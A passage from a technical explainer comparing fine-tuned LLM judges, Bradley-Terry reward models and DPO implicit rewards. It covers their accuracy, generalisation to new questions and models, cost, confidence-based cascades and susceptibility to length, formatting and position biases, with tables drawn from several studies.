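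One possible reason for the gap is that the judge has to learn to answer "No" to a rejected chat answer, which may be good and only slightly worse than its rival, while the Bradley-Terry model only has to give it a lower score. If so, the gap should disappear when the rejected answers are actually wrong, and it did in the second experiment. Razin and colleagues trained the same models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions, and the judge got 97.9% right on held-out pairs, compared with 97.1% for the Bradley-Terry model.

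Neither maths-trained model was very accurate outside maths. On ordinary chat pairs, where guessing would score 50%, the Bradley-Terry model scored 48.7% and the judge 54.0%. On code, the Bradley-Terry model scored 60.4% and the judge 64.5%. The judge was more accurate on both, but a developer who needs to grade chat answers would gain far more from chat training data than from switching to a judge.

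On RewardBench's maths pairs, the maths-trained Bradley-Terry model scored 98.8% and the judge 91.8%, but it is unclear how much of either score reflects mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues note that the preferred answers often put the final result in a box, while the rejected answers put it after a heading, so a model can pick out the preferred answer from its layout.

### Why an implicit reward is different

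The last column of the table above shows a third kind of model, which is easy to confuse with a judge because it also uses token probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The change in an answer's probability can then serve as its score, called an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

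Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same model before training, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues set β to 0.01. If training makes an answer 20 times as probable, the answer's implicit reward is 0.01 × ln 20, or about 0.03.

A judge gives the probability of the word "Yes" after reading the answer, whereas an implicit reward depends on the probability of every word in the answer and is therefore sensitive to wording. Implicit rewards were the least accurate of the three methods on all four versions of the chat pairs.

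The mathematics of a training step explains why. Suppose training changes only the model's last layer, so that the hidden states stay fixed. One step on a pair with hidden states h_c (chosen) and h_r (rejected) changes a scalar head's score for a new answer with hidden state h by an amount proportional to

h · (h_c − h_r)

If h_c = (1, 0), h_r = (0, 1) and a paraphrase of the chosen answer has h = (0.9, 0.2), the chosen answer's score rises by 1 unit and the paraphrase's by 0.7. The paraphrase's score rises because its hidden state is similar to the chosen answer's, even if the two share no words.

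Suppose an implicit reward is trained on one-word answers to prefer "yes" to "no". The last layer has a separate row of weights for each word in the vocabulary, and this training changes only the rows for "yes" and "no". The logits for "certainly" and "nope" stay the same, so the model doesn't learn which of them is better. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simplified case an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on words that weren't in the training data, however long training lasts. With longer answers, a training step can even lower the reward of a good paraphrase.

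An experiment tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers agreed, in phrases such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed. Implicit rewards ranked every original pair correctly but got only about 2% right when both answers were paraphrased. Bradley-Terry models and judges both got 100% right on the paraphrases. Both train on a score computed after the whole answer, so the derivation for a scalar head largely applies to a judge's "Yes" as well.

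A model can learn to recognise good answers through its implicit reward without learning to write them. This is evidence against an older explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, which held that the model has to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested the explanation on a puzzle where the solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the scalar head's 98.0%, even though the same model could not write a single valid route.

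The one success for implicit rewards came after training on chat, when they averaged 72.0% on maths and code, about ten points above the other two methods. Much of this lead comes from the RewardBench maths pairs with the telltale layout, and on RewardMATH implicit rewards did no better than the Bradley-Terry model. Their lead on code remains unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues also found that judges did better on maths and word problems than models trained by DPO. A poor result from a DPO-trained scorer is therefore not evidence against judges that score an answer by the probability of "Yes".

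### What do rationales and repeated sampling add?

In *Generative Verifiers*, a judge that writes rationales chose among several solutions to each problem. Compared with taking the first solution, this raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3% on word-manipulation tasks, from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K (grade-school maths), and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH (competition problems). These gains don't show how much better the judge is than the classifier, because the baseline used neither.

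Results from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, separate the two effects. The classifier and the judge had both learned only from grade-school maths:

| MMLU subject | One solution, no selection | Chosen by classifier | Chosen by judge with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school maths | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College maths | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
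| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, using the judge to choose among solutions raises accuracy by 15.6 points over taking a single solution, but using the classifier instead still raises it by 12.1. The judge's advantage over the classifier is 3.5 points in abstract algebra and only 0.5 in elementary maths, so rationales seem to help most on problems unlike those in training.

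Without rationales, the judge's advantage nearly disappears. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge that answers only "Yes" or "No" was comparable to the classifier or slightly better. Even that small lead may not come from the verdict format, because the judge was also trained to write correct solutions, which improved its verdicts, and the classifier was not. The classifier's training settings were carefully tuned, so it was not an artificially weak baseline.

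A Bradley-Terry baseline might have been slightly stronger. Labels checked against a known answer should contain few errors, and Bradley-Terry models beat classifiers in simulations by Sun and colleagues when labels had few errors.

One of the paper's examples shows how a rationale can help. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each but come with a 20% discount as a bundle. A solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concludes that Tim saves $42. The classifier scored this solution 0.999. The judge calculated the bundle's price, found the discrepancy and gave an average score of 0.0015. The example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the judge catches errors that the classifier misses.

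Repeated sampling accounts for only part of the gain from rationales. On college maths, the judge beat the classifier even with one rationale per solution. For the word-manipulation tasks, a program wrote flawless rationales for training. The judge learned from lists of two to four words, and its results on longer lists came close to those of a perfect checker. Flawless rationales are rarely available for essays or advice, so for those tasks this result is more an upper limit than a prediction.

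Whether the judge is more efficient than the classifier depends on whether its rationales are counted. Zhang and colleagues report that on MATH the judge needed only 5 solutions to match the accuracy the classifier reached with 32, which is 6.4 times fewer. But with 32 rationales for each solution, the judge also writes 160 rationales, while the classifier writes none. In total, the judge requires 165 pieces of text and the classifier 32. If a rationale is about as long as a solution, the judge needs roughly five times as much text to reach the same accuracy.

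### The same base model with far more data

The comparison in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* uses much newer base models. It also adds RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model notices small errors of content and ignores differences of style. All four models below are built on Qwen3-8B:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar reward model) | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
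| Pairwise judge, verdict only | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| The same judge, rationale first | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Hybrid of the two judging modes | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% |

Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, was trained on 20 million annotations, and the judge on 20,000 pairs. With so much more data, the scalar model beats the verdict-only judge on every benchmark. When it writes rationales, the judge comes close to the scalar model on RewardBench and JudgeBench and beats it by 5.6 points on RM-Bench, an impressive result for so little training data. But the judge learned to reason through both SFT and reinforcement learning, and no version learned to write rationales by SFT alone, so the benefit of rationales can't be separated from that of reinforcement learning.

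Wu and colleagues measured what SFT contributes by training a version with reinforcement learning alone, leaving out the stage in which the judge learns to give a direct verdict. That stage evidently also helps when the judge writes a rationale, since without it the scores with rationales were 4.3 points lower on RewardBench, 4.8 lower on RM-Bench and 1.7 lower on JudgeBench. For a 4-billion-parameter judge, leaving out SFT cut the JudgeBench score from 69.4% to 55.1%, because the judge often failed to reach a definite verdict.

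### Reading JudgeBench scores

JudgeBench requires a verdict to hold in both orders of the two responses. This makes the test harder for pairwise judges but not for scalar reward models, whose choice doesn't depend on the order. A scalar model that guessed at random would score 50%, while a pairwise judge would score only about 25%.

A published score therefore depends on whether the judge has to be right in both orders. Wu and colleagues' breakdown of their judge's JudgeBench verdicts adds up to 700 cases, twice the benchmark's 350 pairs, and closely matches the reported accuracy, so they seem to have counted each order as a separate case.

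If so, the 72.4% for the judge with rationales means about 193 errors in 700 cases. If each error affects a different pair, the judge gets only 157 of the 350 pairs right in both orders, or 45%. If it gets both orders wrong whenever it gets one wrong, the figure stays at 72.4%. The scalar reward model scores 73.4% under either rule, so by the benchmark's own rule it leads by at least one point and possibly many more.

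Older results need the same care. Wu and colleagues list eight earlier scalar reward models with JudgeBench scores from 59.7% to 70.2%, alongside GPT-4o at 59.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 56.5% as prompted judges. J1, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, scores 42.0% in its 8-billion-parameter version. Random guessing would score about 50% if each order of the two responses counted separately, so J1 probably gets credit only when its verdict is correct in both orders. Comparing its score directly with the 72.4% would exaggerate the progress since then.

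In 2024, Tan and colleagues used JudgeBench to test early fine-tuned judges, including PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2. They argue that training did little to improve such judges' ability to reason because the preference data contained few hard examples. The judges' base models were also much weaker than Qwen3-8B, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Quick verdicts and slow ones

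The cost of a verdict depends mostly on how much text the model writes. Wu and colleagues measured the time for one verdict:

| Judge | Verdict only | Rationale first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.047 seconds | 21.5 seconds | 460 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.117 seconds | 27.0 seconds | 230 |

A scalar reward model also needs only one pass per answer, so it takes about as much computation as a verdict-only judge. At the 8B speeds, the citation checker would take about 33 hours to examine a million claims one after another with quick verdicts, and about 7,500 hours with slow ones. Processing many claims at once would shorten both times, but the slow method would still need far more computation.

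The hybrid in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* is meant to generate a rationale only when one is likely to help. A single model gives both the quick verdicts and the reasoned ones. It reads the question and both answers and gives probabilities for "A" and "B" as its first word. If it seems confident, the more probable letter becomes the verdict. Otherwise the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the model has been trained to treat as a signal to reason step by step. The model can reuse its computation on the prompt, so making the quick attempt first adds almost no computation.

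The paper describes the quick mode as a scalar-style judgement trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, but the model sees both answers together, so it is a pairwise judge. Its SFT loss is

L = −log σ(p_correct − p_wrong) − log(p_A + p_B)

The first term raises the probability of the correct letter above that of the wrong one, and the second discourages any other first word. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.2, the terms are 0.474 and 0.105. A true Bradley-Terry loss compares unbounded scores for the two answers, while the two probabilities here can differ by at most 1.

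The system uses two measures of the model's confidence. One is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B", which is 0.08 if they are 0.52 and 0.44. The other is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the 20 most probable words other than "A" and "B". A low value means that these other words have a noticeable share of the probability. The system generates a rationale only if both measures fall below thresholds, which Wu and colleagues set at the average values for training examples that the model judged correctly in quick mode.

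Across the three benchmarks, the 8B model judged 38.9% of cases without writing a rationale. It got 214 of these 5,687 verdicts wrong (3.8%), and a rationale would have corrected only 64 of them. The hybrid was as accurate as always writing a rationale and took 27% less time on average. It cut the time by 44% on RewardBench but by less than 10% on JudgeBench, where the model was seldom confident, so a developer with mostly hard cases would save little time.

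Rationales can also make verdicts worse. On JudgeBench, slow reasoning corrected 180 of the quick mode's errors but introduced 127 new ones. Choosing perfectly between the two modes would give 90.3% accuracy, compared with the hybrid's 73.0%. Confidence alone is a poor guide to which mode to trust on these hard questions, since a model can be confident and wrong. Wu and colleagues have tested the hybrid only on pairwise judging with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

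## Does a fine-tuned judge cope with new questions, models and instructions?

A fine-tuned judge is usually less accurate on questions, answers and instructions unlike those in its training data. In tests on hard maths problems, judges' accuracy fell by up to ten percentage points on unfamiliar questions and up to six on answers from newer models. Changing the task format can lower accuracy much more, and has left some judges no better than chance.

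### Four early judges on one another's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets, changing each judge's usual prompt as little as possible. On three of the sets, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the figures are the percentage of verdicts that match the labels. On Prometheus's set, the judge gives a score from 1 to 5, and the figure is the Pearson correlation with the reference scores.

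| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5 (prompted) | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
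| GPT-4 (prompted) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

JudgeLM's accuracy is 14.2 points lower on PandaLM's test than on its own, but not all of that drop is a failure to generalise, because GPT-4's accuracy also drops, by 8.4 points. GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM's test, which favours both GPT-4 and JudgeLM, a judge trained to imitate it, whereas people labelled PandaLM's. PandaLM gets only 69.0% on its own test, less than Auto-J.

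Changing the format hurt performance more. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare answers, and their scores for single answers correlated with the reference scores at about 0.4. Auto-J was trained on both formats and did nearly as well as GPT-3.5. When Prometheus compared two answers in one prompt, it did worse than random guessing. Having it score each answer separately and then comparing the scores raised its accuracy on JudgeLM's test from 24.6% to 54.2%, and tied scores may explain some of the remaining errors. Developers who need a judge for an unfamiliar format can sometimes convert the task into the format it was trained on.

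All four judges learned from single questions and answers, so Huang and colleagues also tried them on longer conversations from MT-Bench. The judges got between 48.7% and 55.2% right, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

The largest gap was on LLMBar, a benchmark with four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished or more detailed than the right one. The fine-tuned judges averaged 25% to 31% accuracy on these sets, and GPT-4 averaged 73%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges must often have preferred the better-looking wrong answer. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, they scored 53% to 70%, and GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

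These comparisons show that the judges were no substitute for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues didn't test the base models without judge training, so we can't tell how much of the weakness came from fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 would probably have done badly on LLMBar anyway.

### Can the judge follow a different instruction?

Suppose the developers of the citation checker have a judge trained to rate overall quality, and they ask it to consider only factual accuracy. If the judge understands the request, a prompt that names the criterion should work better than its usual prompt. Huang and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on tests of factual errors, toxicity and safety:

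| Judge and test | Usual prompt | Prompt naming the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, factual errors in dialogue | 64.5% | 63.1% |
| Auto-J, toxic messages | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| Auto-J, safer of two answers | 71.8% | 86.9% |
| Prometheus, factual errors in dialogue | 53.4% | 51.0% |
| Prometheus, toxic messages | 81.2% | 77.1% |

GPT-4 scored 84.5% on factual errors in dialogue, 94.5% on toxicity and 98.8% on safety when its prompt named the criterion. Huang and colleagues conclude that Auto-J and Prometheus had lost their general ability to understand instructions. Most of the table supports this, and Prometheus's results are especially disappointing because its training data contained 1,000 different rubrics. But the safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy at comparing two answers by 15.1 points, so Auto-J can't have been ignoring its instructions altogether.

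JudgeLM and PandaLM were even worse at following a changed instruction. Both normally give their verdict first, and when Huang and colleagues told them to explain first, they kept to their old format and their accuracy barely changed. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.7 points on JudgeLM's test and 5.6 on PandaLM's.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. This is weaker evidence that fine-tuning does damage, because adding examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%.

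### Does fine-tuning turn a judge into a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argue that these failures occur because fine-tuning on a single task turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, which can sort one kind of input into a few categories and do little else. They repeated the claim when they published the study at a conference in 2025.

To test it, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna that writes its verdict. The second was the same model with its output layer replaced by one that only classifies or scores. The third was DeBERTa, a model about one-twentieth the size that reads text but doesn't generate it.

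| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writes its verdict | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, new output layer | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa comes within about a point of the much larger generative judge on every test except Auto-J's. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because many of Auto-J's examples are longer than the 512 tokens DeBERTa can read. On PandaLM's test, DeBERTa's F1 score is also lower than the generative judge's (51.8 versus 60.8), which suggests that it misses more of the less common verdicts.

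For a fixed task with short inputs, then, a small classifier may do the job at a fraction of the cost. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that two models work in the same way. The correlations between the models' scores are better evidence. On Prometheus's test, the generative Vicuna's scores have a correlation of 0.826 with the reference scores, and the other Vicuna's 0.846. If their errors were unrelated, their scores would correlate with each other at about

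0.826 × 0.846 = 0.70

The actual figure is 0.961, and for DeBERTa and the generative Vicuna it is 0.954. The models therefore make many of the same errors, perhaps because they learned the same patterns from the data. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference scores, which would count against every model equally.

All these tests resemble the training data, so a classifier should do well on them. A better test of the claim would compare the generative and classifier versions on new tasks and instructions. On the existing evidence, the claim fits JudgeLM and PandaLM, which each learned one format and could not use another. It fits Auto-J less well, because that judge handled two formats and made good use of the safety prompt.

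### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger model

Developers can still use a narrow judge if they can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong. Huang and colleagues built a cascade in which the fine-tuned judge decides cases where its confidence is high and GPT-4 decides the rest.

They measure confidence with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. For a judgement of T tokens, the average entropy is

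H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. If a judge gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the entropy of its verdict is 0.325. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.693. Huang and colleagues then subtract the base model's entropy on the same text, so that phrases any language model would find predictable don't count as confidence in the judgement.

The cascade sends the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. The results, averaged over three of the test sets above and a safety test, were:

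| Method | JudgeLM-7B | Auto-J-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge alone | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Random half to GPT-4 (expected) | 74.3% | 74.0% |
| Less confident half to GPT-4 | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 alone | 78.9% | 78.9% |

If a random half of the cases went to GPT-4, the expected accuracy would be the average of the judge's and GPT-4's. Random selection would therefore have provided more than half of the improvement, and choosing the cases by confidence added another 3.2 points for each judge. The cascade came within two points of GPT-4 with half as many GPT-4 calls.

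The confidence measure also worked on unfamiliar data. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM was right in 79.8% of the half of cases where it was more confident, compared with 67.5% of a random half. Subtracting the base model's entropy made little difference overall, so developers could skip that step and avoid running a second model.

Always sending 50% of cases to the stronger model is a crude rule. If the search assistant suddenly gets questions on a new subject, the fine-tuned judge will still decide half of them, even though it may be unreliable on all of them. A fixed confidence threshold would send more cases to the stronger model when the judge becomes less certain. Neither rule catches confident mistakes, and both give up some of the privacy of running a judge locally.

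### What happens when newer models write the answers?

The early judges faced new questions, answers and formats all at once. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat questions and answers as separate distributions, so they can change one without changing the other.

The questions were olympiad-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The answers came from two groups of models. The weaker and mostly older models, such as Gemma-2-9B, solved 17–26% of the maths problems, and the stronger ones, such as Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model wrote which answer. The tests for the two groups used the same questions.

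The judges started from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B or Mistral-24B. The teacher, GPT-4o, wrote several judgements for each pair, each with a rationale and a verdict. SFT used the judgements with the correct verdict as targets. For DPO, each example matched a correct judgement with an incorrect one. A combined method added the two losses.

The table defines the study's five measures and gives the range of results on maths, in percentage points of consistent accuracy. An "old" judge learned from the weaker models' answers, and a "new" judge from the stronger models'.

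| Measure | Calculation | SFT | DPO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | Old judge's accuracy on stronger answers, minus its accuracy on weaker answers | −4.1 to −0.9 | −5.5 to −1.6 | −6.2 to −3.2 |
| Refresh advantage | New judge's accuracy minus old judge's, on stronger answers | +0.3 to +2.0 | +4.3 to +7.0 | +4.0 to +7.6 |
| Backward compatibility | New judge's accuracy minus old judge's, on weaker answers | −3.3 to −1.6 | −2.3 to +0.7 | −2.9 to +2.1 |
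| Compatibility shift | New judge's accuracy on weaker answers, minus its accuracy on stronger answers | −1.9 to +1.9 | −3.4 to −1.3 | −2.6 to −1.7 |
| Question generalisation | Accuracy on new questions, minus accuracy on training questions with new answers | −4.7 to +0.6 | −9.4 to −2.8 | −10.2 to −4.7 |

Every old judge did worse on the stronger models' answers, whatever its base model or training method. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training methods don't produce judges that can reliably evaluate newer models.

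Their full results suggest a simpler explanation for part of the drop, at least for SFT. The base models had no judge training, so they had no old answers to become attached to, yet they lost about as much:

| Base model | Untrained: weaker → stronger answers | SFT on weaker answers: weaker → stronger answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% → 27.8% | 46.1% → 41.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% → 29.1% | 45.9% → 41.9% |
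| Mistral-24B | 40.8% → 38.0% | 47.5% → 46.6% |

The average loss is 3.5 points without training and 3.0 points after SFT, so stronger models' mistakes are probably just harder to spot. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether answers follow instructions, also found that stronger models' answers were harder to evaluate, probably because they are better and differ less in quality.

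The refresh advantage is a better measure of whether the training data is outdated, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Training on stronger answers clearly helped with DPO or the combined method, by 4.0 to 7.6 points. With SFT, the gains were 0.3, 1.1 and 2.0 points. Each test had 2,500 pairs, which gives a standard error of about one point for a single accuracy, so the two smaller SFT gains could be due to chance.

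The gains may be small because SFT taught the judges less than DPO did, so the choice of training examples mattered less. On the stronger models' answers, Mistral-24B improved from 38.0% without training to 47.7% after SFT on those answers, and to 69.7% after DPO.

The pattern was the same on MMLU-Pro, but the effects were smaller. Judges trained on weaker answers lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points on stronger ones, while the untrained models lost about 1.3. Retraining gained 1.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and 2.3 to 4.4 with the other methods.

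Even the stronger group consists of models from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures may not apply to a judge evaluating today's models. The questions in both datasets also have one correct answer, so the figures don't measure how quickly a judge of essays or advice goes out of date.

When the search assistant is updated, the citation checker's developers should run a small test before retraining the judge. They could label a few hundred claims from the new version and run both the fine-tuned judge and its base model on them. If both are less accurate than before by the same amount, the new claims are harder to judge. If only the fine-tuned judge is less accurate, its training data is probably out of date.

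### Continue training the old judge, or start again?

Training an existing judge a little further on newer answers takes less compute than starting again from the base model. Singh and colleagues tested this approach with DPO on the maths problems. They gave each old judge one pass through the stronger models' answers, while a judge trained from the base model made three.

Accuracy on the stronger models' answers was:

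| Base model | Old judge | Old judge, trained further | New judge, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Starting again was still 3.7 to 4.3 points more accurate than further training, which contradicts Singh and colleagues' claim that further training largely removes this advantage. The near-zero values they cite for Ministral and Mistral are the further-trained judge's improvement over the old one, so further training did almost nothing for these two models.

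Further training might still work, because the judges got only one pass and the main results use a setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. With a looser setting, Llama improved more, to 38.4%, but Ministral and Mistral became less accurate than the old judges.

Developers who want to compare older models with current ones also need a new judge to assess the older models' answers accurately. With SFT, the new judges were 1.6 to 3.3 points less accurate than the old ones on the weaker models' answers. Training on a mixture of old and new answers is an obvious way to avoid this loss, but the study didn't test it.

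### New questions

Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers, some to questions from the training data and some to questions the judges had never seen. Of the 18 judges trained on maths, 17 were less accurate on the unseen questions.

This drop comes mostly from training, unlike the drop on stronger answers. Before training, the Ministral and Mistral models each differed in accuracy by less than half a point between the two sets of questions. A trained judge may remember something about a question, such as its correct answer, that helps it judge new answers to that question.

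SFT usually lost least, but this doesn't make it the best method for new questions. On the stronger models' answers, Mistral-24B's accuracy fell by 2.4 points after SFT and 10.2 points after combined training:

| Training of Mistral-24B | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| SFT | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Combined SFT and DPO | 81.3% | 71.1% |

The combined judge is still 23.4 points more accurate than the SFT judge on questions neither has seen. Developers should therefore compare judges by their accuracy on new questions, not by how much accuracy they lose.

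If the same questions come up repeatedly, as in a fixed benchmark, training on them is a legitimate way to gain accuracy. Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-judge for TruthfulQA. A search assistant constantly gets new questions, so only the right-hand column matters for its citation checker.

### Does broader training data help?

If training on a single task makes a judge inflexible, training on many may help. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested this for image judges in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a much newer base model, Qwen3-VL-30B, on six tasks, including judging whether an image matches its description, looks natural or is unsafe. A judge trained on all six tasks together beat single-task judges on four of the six with SFT, and on three with reinforcement learning.

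Every training example showed one image and asked for a "yes" or "no". Wu and colleagues then gave the judge two images and asked which was safer, or which matched a description better. The figures are macro-F1 scores:

| Judge | Better match | Safer image |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| SFT on six tasks | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same tasks | 60.6 | 82.2 |

Training taught the SFT judge something about safety, raising its score on single images from 72.8 to 89.5. But the judge couldn't apply this to choosing between two images, where it scored 49.4, about the same as guessing. The six tasks varied the criterion but never the format, so nothing in them required the judge to handle another format.

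The judge trained by reinforcement learning didn't have this problem. It also reasons before giving its verdict, while the SFT judge was trained only on the labels, so the reasoning may account for some of the difference.

Prometheus is an older example of the same gap. It was trained on 1,000 rubrics for grading single answers, but did not learn to compare two answers. Its successor, Prometheus 2, was trained on both formats and could use both. Broad training data seems to help with the kinds of variation it contains, so developers need to vary the format as well as the subject.

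Another option is to vary the judging instructions. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite a basic judging prompt many times, changing the criteria, how the prompt presents them, the output format and the language. It trained the judge on these prompts first with SFT, to teach it to evaluate step by step, and then with DPO, to teach it to find errors. This removes the single fixed template that Huang and colleagues blamed. To show that it works, researchers would need to train judges with and without the rewritten prompts and compare them on a kind of instruction that neither had seen.

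Modern judges don't always fail when the format changes. In the 2026 study of counterfactual pairs, a Qwen3-8B judge trained only on pairs was slightly better at judging single answers than the untrained model, but much worse than a judge trained on both formats.

### Would a Bradley-Terry model cope better?

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same data as their judges, so we can't tell from their studies whether one would cope better than the judges with new models or questions. A standard Bradley-Terry model takes no instructions, so in one sense it avoids the problem of unfamiliar ones.

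In the closest matched test, from the GRAM study, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model and a pairwise judge on the same preference data, using 40,000 examples in one run and 400,000 in another. They tested both models on 1,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry model was more accurate than the judge on the held-out pairs but less accurate on RewardBench. In their main experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary judge averaged 80.0% on RewardBench, compared with 74.1% for the Bradley-Terry model.

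Wang and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss gives such a strong training signal that the model overfits, while the judge has to read a prompt and two answers together, which makes training harder and memorisation less likely. They call the result preliminary and didn't test this explanation.

The advantage may instead come from seeing both answers at once. Razin and colleagues tested judges that read one answer at a time and found no such advantage on reworded and translated answers. But they used far less training data and different tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable. RewardBench also differs from Wang and colleagues' training data in its questions, its answers and the way its labels were made. A matched comparison on Singh and colleagues' data, using the same questions with answers from weaker and stronger models, would show which of these changes gives the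 judge its advantage.

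## How biased are its verdicts, and how can they be checked?

Fine-tuned judges sometimes choose an answer because it is longer, better formatted or more confident than the alternative. In current tests, they are more susceptible to these biases than strong prompted models or the best scalar reward models. A few hundred human labels are enough to reveal large biases and to correct a reported pass rate, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

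### Separating bias from quality

If a judge favours long answers, the long answers may simply be better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures length bias as the correlation between verdicts and differences in length, which can't rule this out. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes the problem with a Bradley-Terry model that has two extra terms. For answer i shown before answer j,

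P(judge prefers i) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ)

where θ is quality, x is length, c is the judge's preference for length and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Suppose c is 0.3. If c were 0 and every answer's quality were higher by 0.3 times its length, the verdicts would be exactly the same, so collecting more of them can't show which is true. Position is easier, because developers can show the same two answers in both orders.

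Researchers can get round the problem by editing the answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs with human preference labels and had a language model add an irrelevant feature, such as extra length, to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. To test position, they moved the better answer from first place to second. The flip rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong:

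| Model | Type | Length | Formatting | Position | Net loss of accuracy, all biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 2.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 10.3 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned judge | 59.1% | 35.9% | 31.5% | 10.7 |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned judge | 73.8% | 61.9% | 15.5% | 21.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 20.0 |
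| Selene-1-Mini (Llama-3.1-8B) | Fine-tuned judge | 23.9% | 47.9% | 15.1% | 14.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Scalar | 12.5% | 22.2% | – | 2.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Scalar | 15.5% | 20.4% | – | 1.5 |

The last column gives the net loss, which subtracts the verdicts that went from wrong to right, and covers twelve biases for judges and nine for scalar models. The subtraction matters because a judge that often guesses will have a high flip rate even if it is unbiased. JudgeLM got only 53.4% of the original pairs right, so many of its flips are probably noise. But the net loss may understate bias, because for most types of edited pair, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human label.

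### Does fine-tuning reduce the bias?

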